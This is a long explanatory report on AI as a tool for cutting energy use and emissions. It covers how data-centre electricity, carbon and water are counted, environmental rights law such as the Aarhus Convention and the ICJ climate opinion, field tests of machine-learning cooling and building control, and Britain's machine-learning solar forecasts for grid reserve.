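# AI as a tool for saving energy and cutting emissions, and the environmental rights questions raised by its own energy and water use

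## How AI's energy, emissions and water are counted, and what environmental rights are

Engineers use artificial intelligence (AI) to cut energy waste in buildings, to help run electricity grids and to find leaks of greenhouse gases. But AI runs in data centres, which are buildings full of servers that need electricity, water and land, and that affect the people who live near them.

The emissions AI saves are hard to weigh against those it causes. Microsoft's sustainability chief has argued that a large shift to carbon-free energy will not happen without AI. Yet Google's emissions rose 54% from 2019 to 2024, and Microsoft's rose 23.4% from 2020 to 2024, while both companies were aiming for net zero by 2030. In *The environmental impact of ICT*, a review of digital technology's footprint, Rottenberg, Feys and Van der Perre (2026) describe this conflict and blame the absence of a clear answer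 partly on company secrecy and partly on the lack of a standard counting method.

### Electricity

A kilowatt is a unit for the rate at which a device uses electricity. A kilowatt-hour (kWh) is the amount of electricity a one-kilowatt heater uses in an hour. A terawatt-hour (TWh) is a billion kilowatt-hours and is the usual unit for whole countries or industries.

Developers usually describe data centres by their power rather than their energy use, in megawatts (thousands of kilowatts) or gigawatts (millions). A site drawing 100 megawatts continuously for a year would use 0.88 TWh, roughly as much as 100,000 households. Real sites tend to use less than their advertised power implies. The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body that tracks energy use, notes that operators often ask for a larger grid connection than they need at first because they fill the building with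 servers gradually.

AI uses electricity in two main phases, training and inference. Training builds a model once from data, and inference runs the finished model each time someone sends it a request. Engineers at Facebook reported in 2022 that inference took about 70% of the electricity their company used for machine learning, training 20% and earlier experiments 10%. Those figures are several years old and cover recommendation systems as well as chatbots, so they are a rough guide at best. But they show that a figure for training alone can miss most of the electricity a model uses over its lifetime.

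Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is a data centre's total electricity use divided by the electricity its computing equipment uses. The ideal is 1.0, while at a PUE of 1.2, cooling and power distribution add 0.2 kWh to every kilowatt-hour of computing. A data centre with a low PUE can still use an enormous amount of electricity, because the ratio leaves out how much computing the site does. PUE can even improve when less efficient servers draw more power, because fixed overheads such as lighting then make up a smaller share of the total.

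### Emissions

Carbon intensity is the grams of carbon dioxide emitted per kilowatt-hour of electricity. To estimate the emissions from training a model, researchers multiply the hours its chips ran by the power of each chip, then by the PUE, then by the carbon intensity of the grid. They count other greenhouse gases as the amount of carbon dioxide that would cause the same warming.

Training BLOOM, a language model with 176 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), took 433,000 kWh. At 57 grams of emissions per kilowatt-hour, that comes to 25 tonnes, or 30 with a PUE of 1.2. The same table in Rottenberg and colleagues gives 552 tonnes for GPT-3, an OpenAI model of almost the same size. GPT-3 needed about two and a half times as much electricity, counting overheads for both, but most of the gap comes from its grid, which emitted 429 grams per kilowatt-hour.

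Outsiders had to reconstruct many of these numbers. One estimate for GPT-4 is 3,088 tonnes of emissions from 7.2 million kWh. That again works out to 429 grams per kWh, which looks more like an assumption carried over from GPT-3 than a measurement of the grid that served GPT-4.

Companies can also report two different emissions figures for the same electricity. The location-based figure is calculated from the emissions of the grid that the site uses. The market-based figure is calculated after subtracting the clean power the company has bought by contract.

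Suppose a data centre uses 100 million kWh in a year on a grid whose emissions average 400 grams per kWh. Its location-based emissions are 40,000 tonnes. If its owner has also signed contracts with wind farms for 80 million kWh, the market-based method counts those at zero and the other 20 million at 400 grams, so the owner reports 8,000 tonnes. Both figures are correct under their own methods, and the choice of method does not change how much fuel the power stations near the site burned.

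A decent argument for the market-based method is that a long contract can help a developer finance a wind farm that nobody would otherwise have built, and the buyer gets no credit for it in the location-based figure. Technology companies are the largest corporate buyers of renewable power under such contracts, according to *Powering the Digital Economy*, an IEA presentation (Kauf, 2026). But a company can also buy certificates from a wind farm that was running anyway, perhaps far away, and perhaps at hours when its data centre was drawing on gas. Critics of the large technology companies make this complaint, and some think true data centre emissions are much higher than reported. The location-based figure is the better guide to what a site adds to its local grid.

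Both methods count only emissions from electricity. Making chips and servers, and the steel and concrete for the buildings, also emits greenhouse gases, known as embodied emissions. A 2021 review estimated that these make up 30% of the footprint of all digital technology, including phones and networks. The share for AI data centres could differ because operators run their chips hard and replace them often. Switching a data centre to clean electricity doesn't reduce its embodied emissions, so their share of its footprint grows as its power supply gets cleaner.

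### Water

Direct water use is the water that a data centre consumes on site for cooling. Indirect water use is the water consumed by the power plants that supply its electricity. Some estimates also include the water that chip factories need. Cutting direct use may increase indirect use elsewhere, because cooling by evaporation generally takes less electricity than cooling without water.

Water figures also depend on whether they count withdrawal or consumption. Withdrawal is all the water taken from a river, aquifer or pipe. Consumption is the part that does not come back, mostly because it evaporates. The IEA's estimates for the world's data centres in 2023, which Rottenberg and colleagues reproduce, are about 5,500 billion litres withdrawn and 560 billion consumed, so the choice of measure changes the total about tenfold. Consumption could reach 1,200 billion litres in 2030 on current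 trends.

Global totals are less useful for water than for carbon. A tonne of carbon dioxide warms the planet equally wherever it is emitted, but taking a litre of drinking water from a town in a drought does more harm than taking a litre of river water in a wet region.

### Savings

Avoided emissions are the difference between actual emissions and an estimate of what they would have been without the AI system. The estimate describes a counterfactual, which can't be observed. Suppose an office block used 1,000 megawatt-hours for heating last winter and 900 this winter, after its owner installed an AI controller. If this winter was milder and the old controls would have used only 930, the controller saved 30 megawatt-hours, not 100.

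Analysts can improve the guess by switching the system on and off on alternate days, comparing the building with similar ones, or modeling its expected use from weather and occupancy. Converting saved electricity into avoided emissions requires another guess, about which power station would have supplied it. Some claims are weaker still. Video calls are a standard example of digital technology cutting emissions, but a call avoids a flight only if the people on it would have flown. The company that sells the system also often does the calculation, and it has a reason to choose a baseline that exaggerates the savings.

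The rebound effect is the extra use that follows when efficiency makes something cheaper. It can cancel some or all of the saving, as when a household keeps its rooms warmer because its heating system costs less to run.

### The present scale

All data centres, including those that store email and stream films, used 485 TWh of electricity in 2025, 17% more than the year before, the IEA reported in April 2026. Consumption at AI-focused data centres, which companies build mainly to train and run AI models, rose 50%. The agency's central projection is that all data centres will use about 950 TWh in 2030, or around 3% of the world's electricity demand.

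Consumption has to grow by about 14% a year to double in five years, slightly less than it grew in 2025. The agency's central projection has barely changed since its 2025 report, despite booming investment, because equipment is scarce. Kauf lists gas turbines, transformers, grid connections and memory chips among the bottlenecks. In Kauf's figures, AI-optimised sites triple their consumption between 2025 and 2030, while conventional sites increase theirs by 40%.

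The projection could prove too high or too low. According to the IEA, the energy used per AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year. But people are also turning to uses such as video generation and agents (programs that carry out tasks in many steps), which can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple text answer. The agency thinks demand after 2030 could be well above its central projection, and it wants technology companies to disclose more. AI's current share is also unclear, because AI runs in ordinary data centres as well as AI-focused ones, and estimates of the total vary widely.

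Three percent is a small share of world electricity, but the load is very unevenly spread. Data centres take about 20% of Ireland's electricity. Almost half of US data centre capacity is in five regions, and of the 21 large AI data centres under construction in the United States, 19 are within 65 kilometres of a city of at least 100,000 people. Disputes mostly start in these places, among neighbours who share a grid, a water supply or the air with a data centre, and they can use several layers of law.

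### The right to a healthy environment

On 28 July 2022 the UN General Assembly adopted *The human right to a clean, healthy and sustainable environment* (2022), which recognised that right, by 161 votes to none, with 8 abstentions. The resolution called on states, international organisations and businesses to adopt policies and share good practice. It set no limits on pollution and created no body to hear complaints. Resolutions like this are recommendations, so the vote by itself was not legally binding.

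The right has more force inside countries. More than a hundred states have written some version of it into their constitutions or laws, according to *Advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice* (2025), an opinion of the UN's highest court published by the UN General Assembly. The judges treated the 2022 vote as evidence that states accept the right. They also relied on human rights treaties, which do bind the states that have joined them. The judges found it hard to see how a state could honour those treaties without protecting a healthy environment, because people cannot fully enjoy their rights to life, health, food and water in a ruined one. This reasoning ties the right to existing treaty duties, and a government can still dispute how much the right adds to them.

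### Rights to information, participation and a court

Procedural environmental rights are more specific, and two regional treaties make them binding on the states that have joined. The older is the Aarhus Convention, signed in Denmark in 1998. It has 48 parties, according to the Solicitors Journal's *UK defies Aarhus Convention compliance*. The text, which the Centre for International Law reproduces as *Aarhus Convention on Access to Information* (1998), covers three things.

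Anyone may ask a public authority for environmental information without giving a reason, and the authority must normally answer within a month, or two for a complicated request. A resident could ask a water agency how much water a proposed data centre would draw. Officials may refuse to protect commercial secrets, but they must read that exception narrowly and weigh the public interest. They may not use it to withhold emissions information that is relevant to protecting the environment. Water consumption is not obviously an emission, so an operator has some room to ask for secrecy. Officials may also refuse if they do not hold the information, so the public may be unable to get a figure that only the company has.

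The public must also have a say in decisions on permits for listed activities, and for unlisted ones that the state decides may significantly affect the environment. Participation has to start early, while all options are still open. People must be able to see a description of the site, the expected emissions, the main effects and the alternatives the applicant studied. The authority must then take "due account" of what they say, though it does not have to agree with them.

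Finally, people must be able to challenge a refusal of information or an unlawful permit before a court or another independent body. Environmental groups that meet national requirements automatically have enough of an interest to sue over a permit. Procedures must be fair, timely and "not prohibitively expensive", and remedies must include court orders to stop an activity where appropriate.

The Escazú Agreement guarantees the same rights in Latin America and the Caribbean, and adds protection for environmental defenders. Governments adopted it in Costa Rica in 2018, and it entered into force in 2021. It had 19 parties in April 2026, including Chile and Uruguay, according to ECLAC, the UN's economic commission for the region.

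Enforcement is weak, even under the Aarhus Convention. A committee reviews whether states comply, and its findings become official interpretations of the treaty once the parties endorse them. The convention calls this review "non-confrontational, non-judicial and consultative". Before the parties met in Geneva in November 2025, the United Kingdom signalled that it would refuse to endorse findings by the committee. Barritt and Leino-Sandberg wrote in a blog post that both the committee and a separate mechanism for protecting environmental defenders were under threat at the meeting.

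### The court's climate opinion and the 2026 resolution

The International Court of Justice issued a unanimous opinion on climate change on 23 July 2025. The UN General Assembly had asked what states must do about greenhouse gases and what follows if they fail. The court found that states have duties under the climate treaties, human rights law and customary law, which is the set of rules that bind states because states generally follow them as law. Customary law requires each state to use all the means at its disposal to prevent significant harm to the climate, under a standard of care the court called stringent.

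The judges held that a state breaks the law when it fails to take the measures within its power, not simply by emitting greenhouse gases. Their examples of such failures include not regulating emissions and not carrying out environmental impact assessments. Another state can hold it responsible without proving damage, but to win compensation, an injured state must show "a sufficiently direct and certain causal nexus" between the breach and its loss. The judges accepted that this link is harder to establish for climate change than for local pollution, but held that it is not impossible.

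An advisory opinion is not binding, but UNifeed, the UN's video service, says in *UN / Climate Change Resolution* (2026) that such opinions carry legal and moral authority. On 20 May 2026 the UN General Assembly welcomed the opinion in *Advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice* (2026) and called on all states to comply with the duties the court had identified. It also called on them to ensure that Indigenous peoples, local communities and others take part in decisions on climate action, including through access to information and justice.

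The vote was 141 to 8, with 28 abstentions. Belarus, Iran, Israel, Liberia, Russia, Saudi Arabia, the United States and Yemen voted against, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Strengthens Fight against Climate Change*, a press summary of the session. This resolution is not binding either. Schonhardt reported in *UN climate resolution passes despite US opposition* (2026) that the final draft was weaker than the original. Canada voted for it but called the resolution's account of the advisory opinion incomplete and sometimes inaccurate. The Secretary-General is to report in 2027 on ways to improve compliance, and the Assembly will return to the subject in 2028, according to Northeastern University School of Law's *UN General Assembly Adopts Resolution Endorsing Advisory Opinion on Climate Change* (2026).

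The American delegate objected that the Assembly was asking states to comply with "so-called obligations" drawn from non-binding conclusions, and that the climate treaties are the only source of climate duties. Saudi Arabia argued similarly. They are right that neither an opinion nor a resolution can create a duty, but the judges had unanimously found that the duties already existed. They held that the climate treaties do not generally displace other rules, and that the customary duty to prevent harm applies even to states outside those treaties. This matters in practice because President Trump has withdrawn the United States from the Paris Agreement and begun to leave the UN's framework climate convention.

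### How far any of this reaches companies

None of these texts places a directly enforceable duty on the company that owns a data centre. The 2022 resolution names businesses but only urges them to act. The Aarhus Convention requires states to "encourage" companies with a significant environmental impact to inform the public, so a company can decline unless national law requires it to do so.

The court's opinion affects companies mainly through states. It includes a duty to regulate private companies, and a state may be responsible if it fails to limit emissions from companies under its jurisdiction. A state is therefore not in breach just because a data centre runs gas turbines, but it might be if it fails to regulate them. In *Defining state obligations in a warming world*, the law firm HSF Kramer expects the opinion to affect companies through such regulation and a higher risk of climate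 lawsuits. The opinion concerns greenhouse gases, so it offers little to a town whose complaint is about its water supply.

The Aarhus Convention requires states to let members of the public challenge private parties, including companies, that break national environmental law, though each state may set conditions on who can sue. This right depends on the strength of the national law, because it does not help against a company that complies with weak rules. The United States belongs to neither Aarhus nor Escazú, so an American who wants to stop a data centre's turbines has to rely on American law.

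## Machine-learning control of cooling in Google's data centres

In 2016 Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind announced that machine learning, in which a program finds patterns in data instead of following hand-written rules, had cut the energy used to cool Google's servers by up to 40%. The figure remains the industry's best-known benchmark, according to the Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026), a briefing for data centre operators. Later field tests have also found savings, though mostly smaller ones. Cooling is only part of a site's electricity use, so a large cut in cooling energy may reduce the total only slightly.

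### What a cooling plant does

Servers turn nearly all their electricity into heat. At a typical large site, fans blow air past the servers and then over coils of chilled water, which carries the heat away. A chiller, which works like a refrigerator, moves the heat into a second loop of water, which releases it outdoors through cooling towers, where some of the water evaporates. In cold weather the plant can run without the chillers and rely on the outside air. Large offices, hospitals and campuses use much the same equipment.

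An operator can change how many chillers, pumps and towers run, how cold the chillers make the water, how fast the pumps move it and how far the towers cool the second loop. These choices affect each other. Running the towers harder takes more electricity, but it gives the chillers colder water to release heat into, so the chillers use less. The best balance shifts with the weather and the load, which is the amount of heat to remove. At one plant, running two chillers instead of one used more electricity at low load and less at high load. Most plants follow fixed rules that engineers wrote, and no practical set of rules covers every combination.

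### The control loop

The fullest public description of how AI handles this comes from Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022), in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*. They worked at DeepMind, Google and Trane, a building-controls company, and they describe their algorithm as similar to the one in Google's data centres. It repeats these steps every five minutes:

1. The program reads 50 measurements, such as water temperatures, flow rates and which machines are running.
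2. It generates up to 100,000 combinations of 12 settings, all within fixed limits such as the permitted range of water temperatures.
3. Ten neural networks (programs that learn to make predictions from examples) predict how much energy the plant would use with each combination over the next 15 minutes. They also predict readings that have to stay within 24 further limits, which protect the equipment and the occupants' comfort.
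4. The program discards combinations that are likely to break a limit. It leaves a wider margin where the ten networks disagree, because disagreement is a sign of uncertainty.
5. It usually picks the remaining combination with the lowest predicted energy use, marking down uncertain ones. About 5% of the time it tries a promising but uncertain one instead, to learn from the result.
6. The building's own control system checks the settings and applies them. The networks then retrain every day on the growing record of what happened.

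This is a form of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to make choices that earn a higher numerical reward. Here the reward is higher when the plant uses less energy. If no combination passes the checks, the building goes back to its fixed rules, and staff can switch the program off at any time.

Getting this to work took a lot of engineering. The team had months of records from the old rules, but those rules had nearly always chosen the same settings, so the networks learned to ignore the settings and predict energy use from the weather and the load alone. The team then trained only on data from days when the program was in control, although the rules had produced about ten times as much. The team also left the number of running chillers to a hand-written rule, because that choice needs a forecast two hours ahead.

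### From advice to automatic control

The first version of the control system only gave advice. *DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%* (Evans and Gao, 2016) describes neural networks that predicted a site's future power usage effectiveness (PUE). Other networks predicted temperature and pressure over the next hour so the system could avoid unsafe settings.

Google tested the system at one live data centre by switching its recommendations on and off. On the day shown in the published graph, PUE dropped sharply when the recommendations were on and rose again afterwards. This is a good design because little else is likely to change at the moment of switching. But Google published only one "typical day" and did not say how long the test lasted. It also described the saving as "up to" 40% in one place and consistently 40% in another, so the average across a year is unclear.

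Operators found it too much work to apply the recommendations by hand. Gamble and Gao (2018) reported in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* that the system was now controlling the cooling directly in several Google data centres. It had eight safety mechanisms, including checks on every action both in the cloud and by the site's own controls.

The system cut electricity use per unit of cooling by 12% at launch and by around 30% nine months later, compared with the sites' performance before AI control. This baseline is weaker than the 2016 one because weather, load and equipment may also have changed. Gamble and Gao attributed the improvement to more training data, but some of it may have been seasonal. They plotted a twelve-month average, which would even out the seasons after a full year, but the system had been in place for only months. One operator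 praised it for using winter conditions to make colder water.

Google also published a peer-reviewed experiment that year. In *Data Center Cooling using Model-predictive Control* (Lu, Ryu and colleagues, 2018), a program learned within a few hours to manage temperature and airflow on a server floor, which is a narrower job than running the chillers and cooling towers.

The best-designed tests of the DeepMind approach took place outside data centres. Luo and colleagues ran their program for three months each at a university's cooling plant and at a building with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. The program and Trane's rules controlled the plant on alternate days. The team excluded data from the first two hours after each handover and compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and loads.

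The program used 9% less energy than Trane's rules at the university and 13% less at the mixed-use building, and it kept within the comfort limits about as often. Engineers had improved those rules before the tests, so the gain over an average plant could be larger. But the tests ran between the hottest and coldest parts of the year, and the savings were smaller in hot weather, when machines run near full capacity and the program has fewer options. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) treats the tests as two live experiments, not as evidence of a lasting rollout.

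### From a saving on cooling to a saving on the site

Evans and Gao reported that their 40% cut in cooling energy reduced PUE overhead, the electricity a site uses beyond its computing, by 15%, so cooling must have made up about three-eighths of that overhead. Cooling's share is larger at many sites, so the table also shows the extreme case in which cooling is the whole overhead. In both columns, the computing equipment uses 100 units of electricity and the AI saves 40% of the cooling energy.

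| | PUE of 1.5 | PUE of 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Overhead | 50 units | 10 units |
| Whole site | 150 units | 110 units |
| Saving if cooling is three-eighths of overhead | 7.5 units, or 5.0% of the site | 1.5 units, or 1.4% of the site |
| Saving if cooling is all of the overhead | 20 units, or 13.3% of the site | 4 units, or 3.6% of the site |

The same 40% cut saves almost four times as much energy at the less efficient site. Google is near the right-hand column. Its *Read our 11th annual Environmental Report* puts the company's energy overhead at 83% below the industry average, which fits a PUE of roughly 1.1 against 1.5. Google therefore has less to gain from this technique than most operators, although it made the technique famous.

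People have also exaggerated the claim when repeating it. Data Centre Magazine (2026) reported a 15% improvement in PUE across Google's global fleet, whereas Evans and Gao claimed a 15% reduction in the overhead at one site. A 15% cut in a PUE of 1.1 would give 0.94, which is impossible because a site can't use less electricity than the computers inside it.

### Newer tests in data centres

*Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that controlled the fans and water valves of air-cooling units in two server rooms at a large commercial data centre in China. It ran for more than 2,000 hours in 2024. The program learned entirely from past operating records, without experimenting on live servers. Its performance was compared with that of the site's standard controllers, which adjust each unit separately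 according to its own sensors.

The units' energy use relative to the servers' fell by 14% to 21%, and no server aisle overheated. But under the old controllers the units had used only about 4% to 6% as much electricity as the servers, so the saving is around 1% of the servers' consumption. This figure excludes the chillers. The program tended to slow the fans and open the water valves slightly wider, which could shift some work to the chillers, though Zhan and colleagues expect this effect to be marginal.

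The 20% and 21% figures compare runs in the autumn with a baseline from two days in May. In a more convincing comparison, of two consecutive fortnights in June and July, the program was more efficient at every level of server load. Global Data Solutions, which employed some of the researchers, paid for part of the work.

Some newer claims rest on weaker evidence. FLUIX AI (2026), which sells cooling software, said in a press release that its program had run the cooling at a data centre in Knoxville, Tennessee, for several months without breaching service limits. The company reported a 6.6% improvement in PUE and a modelled saving of 0.4 megawatt-hours a day, or about 17 kilowatts on average.

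*Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026), a review of the field, concludes that evidence from real sites has not kept up with the algorithms, and that some controllers have performed worse as conditions changed. The Uptime Institute warns operators that published savings may be a poor guide to savings at their own sites.

### Tests in ordinary buildings

There are many more published tests in homes and offices, and they show how easily a trial can exaggerate savings. Khabbazi, Pergantis and colleagues (2025) reviewed 104 papers containing 206 field tests in *Lessons learned from field demonstrations of model predictive control and reinforcement learning*. Model predictive control uses a model of the building to plan several hours ahead, carries out the first step and then plans again. The reviewers judged that 71% of the tests used methods that could mislead.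 The other tests cut costs by an average of 16% in homes and 13% in commercial buildings, with longer tests given more weight.

About a quarter of the tests compared the new controller with a simulation of the old one, and these tended to show larger savings. A simulation can easily be wrong by 10% to 20%, which is as large as the savings being measured. Short tests also showed larger savings. In homes, cost savings averaged 57% in tests of under a week and 22% in longer ones. A likely reason is that a new heating controller starts with warm walls and floors and leaves them cooler, so the old controller has to use extra energy to reheat them.

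Tests in only part of a commercial building reported energy savings of 27%, against 13% for whole buildings. Khabbazi and Kircher (2026), in *Small HVAC Control Demonstrations in Larger Buildings Often Overestimate Savings*, worked out why. If a controller lets one room cool down in winter, heat flows in from the rooms next door, and their heating has to work harder. When energy prices change slowly, the size of the error is a simple ratio:

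overstatement ÷ true saving = heat flow to neighbouring rooms ÷ heat flow to outdoors

Both flows are expressed per degree of temperature difference. A room with no outside walls has no heat flow to the outdoors, so any saving measured there is not real.

They illustrated this by simulating a small building in Indiana during a five-day cold snap, with a smart controller running a quarter of the floor. That quarter's interior walls let through twice as much heat as its exterior walls, so the formula predicts that the true saving will be a third of the apparent saving. The quarter's heating bill fell by $1.83, or 18%. The bill for the rest of the building rose by $1.21, which left a real saving of $0.62, or 1.5% of the whole building's bill.

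*Comparative Field Deployment of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* (Mulayim, Pergantis and colleagues, 2025) compares the two methods after running each for a month in the same occupied house in Indiana. Relative to a constant thermostat setting, reinforcement learning saved 20.9% of the heat pump's energy after adjusting for weather, and model predictive control saved 18.1%. The 95% confidence intervals were wide, at 2.6% to 38.3% and 4.4% to 30.9%, so the test can't show which method saves more. Reinforcement learning also kept the house cooler, and the occupants complained of discomfort three times, so part of its saving came from making the house less comfortable. The team estimated that reinforcement learning would need two days of control work for a new house, against five for model predictive control.

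### Where the saved power goes

A data centre that uses less power for cooling can run more servers with the power it saves, and some companies sell cooling software on this basis. FLUIX AI advertised up to about 130 kilowatts of "potential power headroom" if its system ran the whole Knoxville site. Jim Gao, who co-wrote both DeepMind announcements, now runs Phaidra, a cooling-control company. Phaidra's *breakthrough AI driven liquid cooling management* offers advice on safely raising temperatures to "drive more revenue-generating compute". According to GeekWire, operators often over-cool their buildings in case a burst of AI work heats the chips, and Phaidra's program monitors for the rise in power use that comes before the heat.

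If the operator fills the headroom with servers, the site draws as much from the grid as before but does more computing. That still saves electricity overall if the operator would otherwise have installed those servers elsewhere. None of these tests followed a site's total consumption for long enough to tell.

Google's electricity demand rose 37% in 2025, to about 3.5 times its 2019 level, according to Axios' *Google's AI boom sends emissions, power use soaring* (2026). Its data centres used 11.8 TWh more than in 2024, an increase of almost 39%, according to New Project Media's *Google's global electricity consumption grew to 43.6 TWh last year*. Those figures imply that the data centres used about 42 TWh in total. Even the 3.6% saving from the extreme case in the table would be only 1.5 TWh, about an eighth of one year's growth. Google was building AI infrastructure faster than it was improving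 efficiency. The rebound effect probably explains little of the growth, because saving a few percent on electricity makes computing only slightly cheaper.

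## Running an electricity grid with machine learning: forecasts in Great Britain

Machine learning can save fuel at power stations by giving grid operators better forecasts of solar and wind power. In a well-documented example from Great Britain, errors in solar forecasts fell by about 40%, but the savings in money and carbon that the developers report are estimates, not measurements.

### Why a grid needs reserve

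Grids store very little electricity, so supply has to match demand every second. Britain's grid runs at 50 hertz, so the current completes 50 cycles a second. When demand exceeds supply, the generators slow down and the frequency falls. If it falls too far, equipment disconnects to protect itself and a blackout can follow. The National Energy System Operator (NESO), which runs Great Britain's grid, pays power stations and batteries to raise or lower their output to keep supply and demand in balance. The power must also reach the people who need it without exceeding the network's limits. NESO's *Balancing costs* explains that flows above those limits put equipment at risk.

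Reserve is power that the operator arranges in advance and keeps on standby. Upward reserve adds power when demand is higher than forecast or generation is lower, and downward reserve takes power away. The less certain the forecast, the more reserve the operator needs. Batteries and customers that cut their demand, including some data centres, can supply some of it.

Gas plants also supply reserve, burning fuel to do so. A large gas plant can take hours to start from cold, so one that has to respond within minutes must already be running below full output. A 400-megawatt plant running at 200 megawatts has 200 megawatts of spare capacity, known as headroom. But the 200 megawatts it generates displace power from another source, which may be solar or wind on a bright or windy day. The plant also burns more gas per kilowatt-hour at half output than at full.

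Solar power makes this harder because British panels mostly feed local networks, where NESO can't see their output directly. Their output appears to NESO as lower demand. On 12 July 2026 solar output peaked at 15.8 gigawatts, and the demand NESO saw fell to 12.9 gigawatts. If clouds arrive an hour earlier than forecast, NESO sees an unexpected jump in demand.

### How the solar forecast works

Open Climate Fix is a non-profit organisation that Jack Kelly, formerly of Google DeepMind, and Dan Travers founded in 2019. It worked with NESO to build a forecasting program called Quartz Solar. pv magazine's *AI powered solar forecasting helps UK grid operator reduce balancing costs* (2025) and NESO's own project report describe how it works:

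1. The program collects satellite images in 12 bands of wavelengths, which show where the clouds are. It adds forecasts from two weather services, covering sunlight, cloud, wind, temperature and snow depth, and estimates of recent solar output based on more than 1,000 sites.
2. For the next six hours, a neural network predicts the output at each of about 300 points where local networks meet the national grid, and the program combines the results.
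3. For more than eight hours ahead, a simpler model predicts the national total directly. Between six and eight hours the program blends the two. The forecast extends to 36 hours.
4. Alongside the most likely output, the program gives a low and a high figure. Actual output should fall below the low figure one time in ten and above the high figure one time in ten.

The program updates its forecast every 15 minutes, whereas the weather forecasts NESO used before came about every six hours. Fresh satellite images help most in forecasting the next hour or two, when the best guide to cloud is where the clouds are now and which way they are moving.

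### How much the errors fell

NESO's *Solar PV Nowcasting* (2026), the project's closing report, gives several comparisons. The one most favourable to the new model is an early test on data from 2021, which was not used in training. For forecasts up to two hours ahead, NESO's existing method had an average error of 650 megawatts and the new model 233, so the old error was 2.8 times as large. Open Climate Fix's *National Energy System Operator adopts AI solar forecasting to save £30m* (2025), which announced the tool's adoption, repeats the 2.8 figure without the date or the two-hour limit.

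In a later comparison, which is a better guide to everyday performance, Quartz Solar's errors were 38% and 39% lower than those of the two forecasts NESO was using. The gap has since widened to about 40% for forecasts up to eight hours ahead. One of the older forecasts had errors of a gigawatt on 23% of days, compared with 5% for Quartz Solar. This may be the most useful result, because an operator sizes its reserve for days with large errors.

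The forecast needed little computing. The developers built two computers with a total of six graphics chips and rented some cloud machines. If the six chips drew 500 watts each all year, they would use about 26,000 kilowatt-hours, which would produce around 10 tonnes of emissions even on a grid that emits 400 grams per kilowatt-hour. Dixon, Bieker and Pérez-Ortiz (2022), in *Comparing the carbon costs and benefits of low-resource solar nowcasting*, estimated that the carbon such forecasts save may exceed their own footprint by several orders of magnitude. Bieker worked at Open Climate Fix, so the estimate is not independent, but the savings could be far smaller than estimated and still exceed the footprint.

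### From a better forecast to less reserve

Open Climate Fix says the forecast saves £30 million and 300,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. NESO's closing report also gives £30 million, as an upper limit, and a carbon saving in the hundreds of thousands of tonnes. NESO derives both figures from a cut in reserve of up to 96 megawatts in each half-hour. The project's success criteria included a "measured change in balancing costs & CO2 emissions", but NESO reported estimates.

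The reserve figure closely matches the result of a test by the Smith Institute, a mathematics consultancy that built a machine-learning tool for setting reserve. NESO used to hold reserve at fixed levels based on past errors. The new tool adjusts the level to expected conditions, and in early results it needed about 300 megawatts less on average, according to NESO's *Dynamic Reserve Setting innovation project seeks to reduce balancing costs*. Kalair (2024), in *Dynamic Reserve Setting*, then replayed past data to see whether the Open Climate Fix forecasts would reduce the reserve further.

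With the new forecasts, the tool set 85 megawatts less upward reserve six hours ahead and 98 megawatts less at 11am the day before. The risk of having too little reserve rose slightly. The tool was supposed to leave too little in 0.3% of half-hours, but the actual rate rose from 0.6% to 0.8% for the six-hour version and from 1.1% to 1.3% for the day-ahead version.

Some of the saving therefore came from taking more risk. When Kalair removed the national solar forecast from the day-ahead version, the shortfall rate was also 1.3%, and the tool still held 50 megawatts less reserve than before. At equal risk, the new forecasts cut the reserve by about 48 megawatts more than using no national solar forecast did, which is roughly half the headline figure.

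The range around the forecast mattered more than the central prediction. The new forecasts brought no clear benefit without the low and high figures, and none for downward reserve. Kalair found that time of day, season and wind influenced the amount of reserve far more than solar did.

Other operators are trying the same approach. *Dynamic reserve* (2026) describes how MISO, which runs the grid across much of the central United States, uses machine learning to forecast uncertainty on its grid and set reserve requirements in its market. Large AI loads are among the sources of variability that prompted the change.

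### A worked example

The numbers below are illustrative, and they show how a cut in forecast error turns into fuel and carbon savings.

- **Errors.** Solar forecast errors have a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 600 megawatts. All other errors, such as those in demand and wind, have one of 800. The two are independent and follow a bell curve, so together they have a standard deviation of √(600² + 800²) = 1,000 megawatts.
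- **Reserve.** The operator wants enough upward reserve for 99.7% of half-hours. On a bell curve that takes 2.75 standard deviations, or 2,750 megawatts.
- **Better forecast.** Solar errors fall by 40%, to 360 megawatts. The combined figure becomes √(360² + 800²) = 877, and the reserve falls to about 2,410 megawatts, a saving of 340.
- **Hours.** Solar output is large enough to matter for 3,000 hours a year, so the operator avoids 340 × 3,000 megawatt-hours of headroom, or about 1 TWh.
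- **Gas plants.** Plants that provide headroom run at half output, so each megawatt of headroom comes with a megawatt of generation. They burn 2.0 kWh of gas per kWh of electricity at half output and 1.8 at full output. Each kWh of gas emits 200 grams of carbon dioxide.

A 40% cut in solar forecast errors reduces the reserve by only 12%, because the other errors remain and the larger ones account for most of the total. The carbon saving depends on what replaces the gas plants that no longer have to run.

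| What happens without the extra reserve | Gas saved per year | Carbon dioxide saved per year |
|---|---|---|
| Solar or wind power that was going to waste replaces the plants' output | 2 TWh | 400,000 tonnes |
| Other gas plants, running at full output, replace it | 0.2 TWh | 40,000 tonnes |
| Batteries were providing the reserve anyway | Almost none | Almost none |

The estimated saving varies at least tenfold across the rows, although the forecast is equally good in each. Open Climate Fix's figure of 300,000 tonnes looks like the most generous case. Cutting reserve by 96 megawatts in every half-hour of the year gives 0.84 TWh of headroom, which at 360 grams per kilowatt-hour comes to 303,000 tonnes. To save that much, each megawatt of avoided reserve would have to let clean power replace a megawatt of gas generation, day and night. That sometimes happens on a sunny afternoon, but it can't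 happen all year.

The financial savings are also uncertain. NESO gives a second estimate of over £40 million a year, based on a rule of thumb that each 10-megawatt cut in the demand forecast error saves about £20 million. It also found that Quartz Solar cut that error by 8%. On an error of around 630 megawatts, that is about 50 megawatts, which would be worth £100 million under the same rule.

### What happened on the grid in 2025 and 2026

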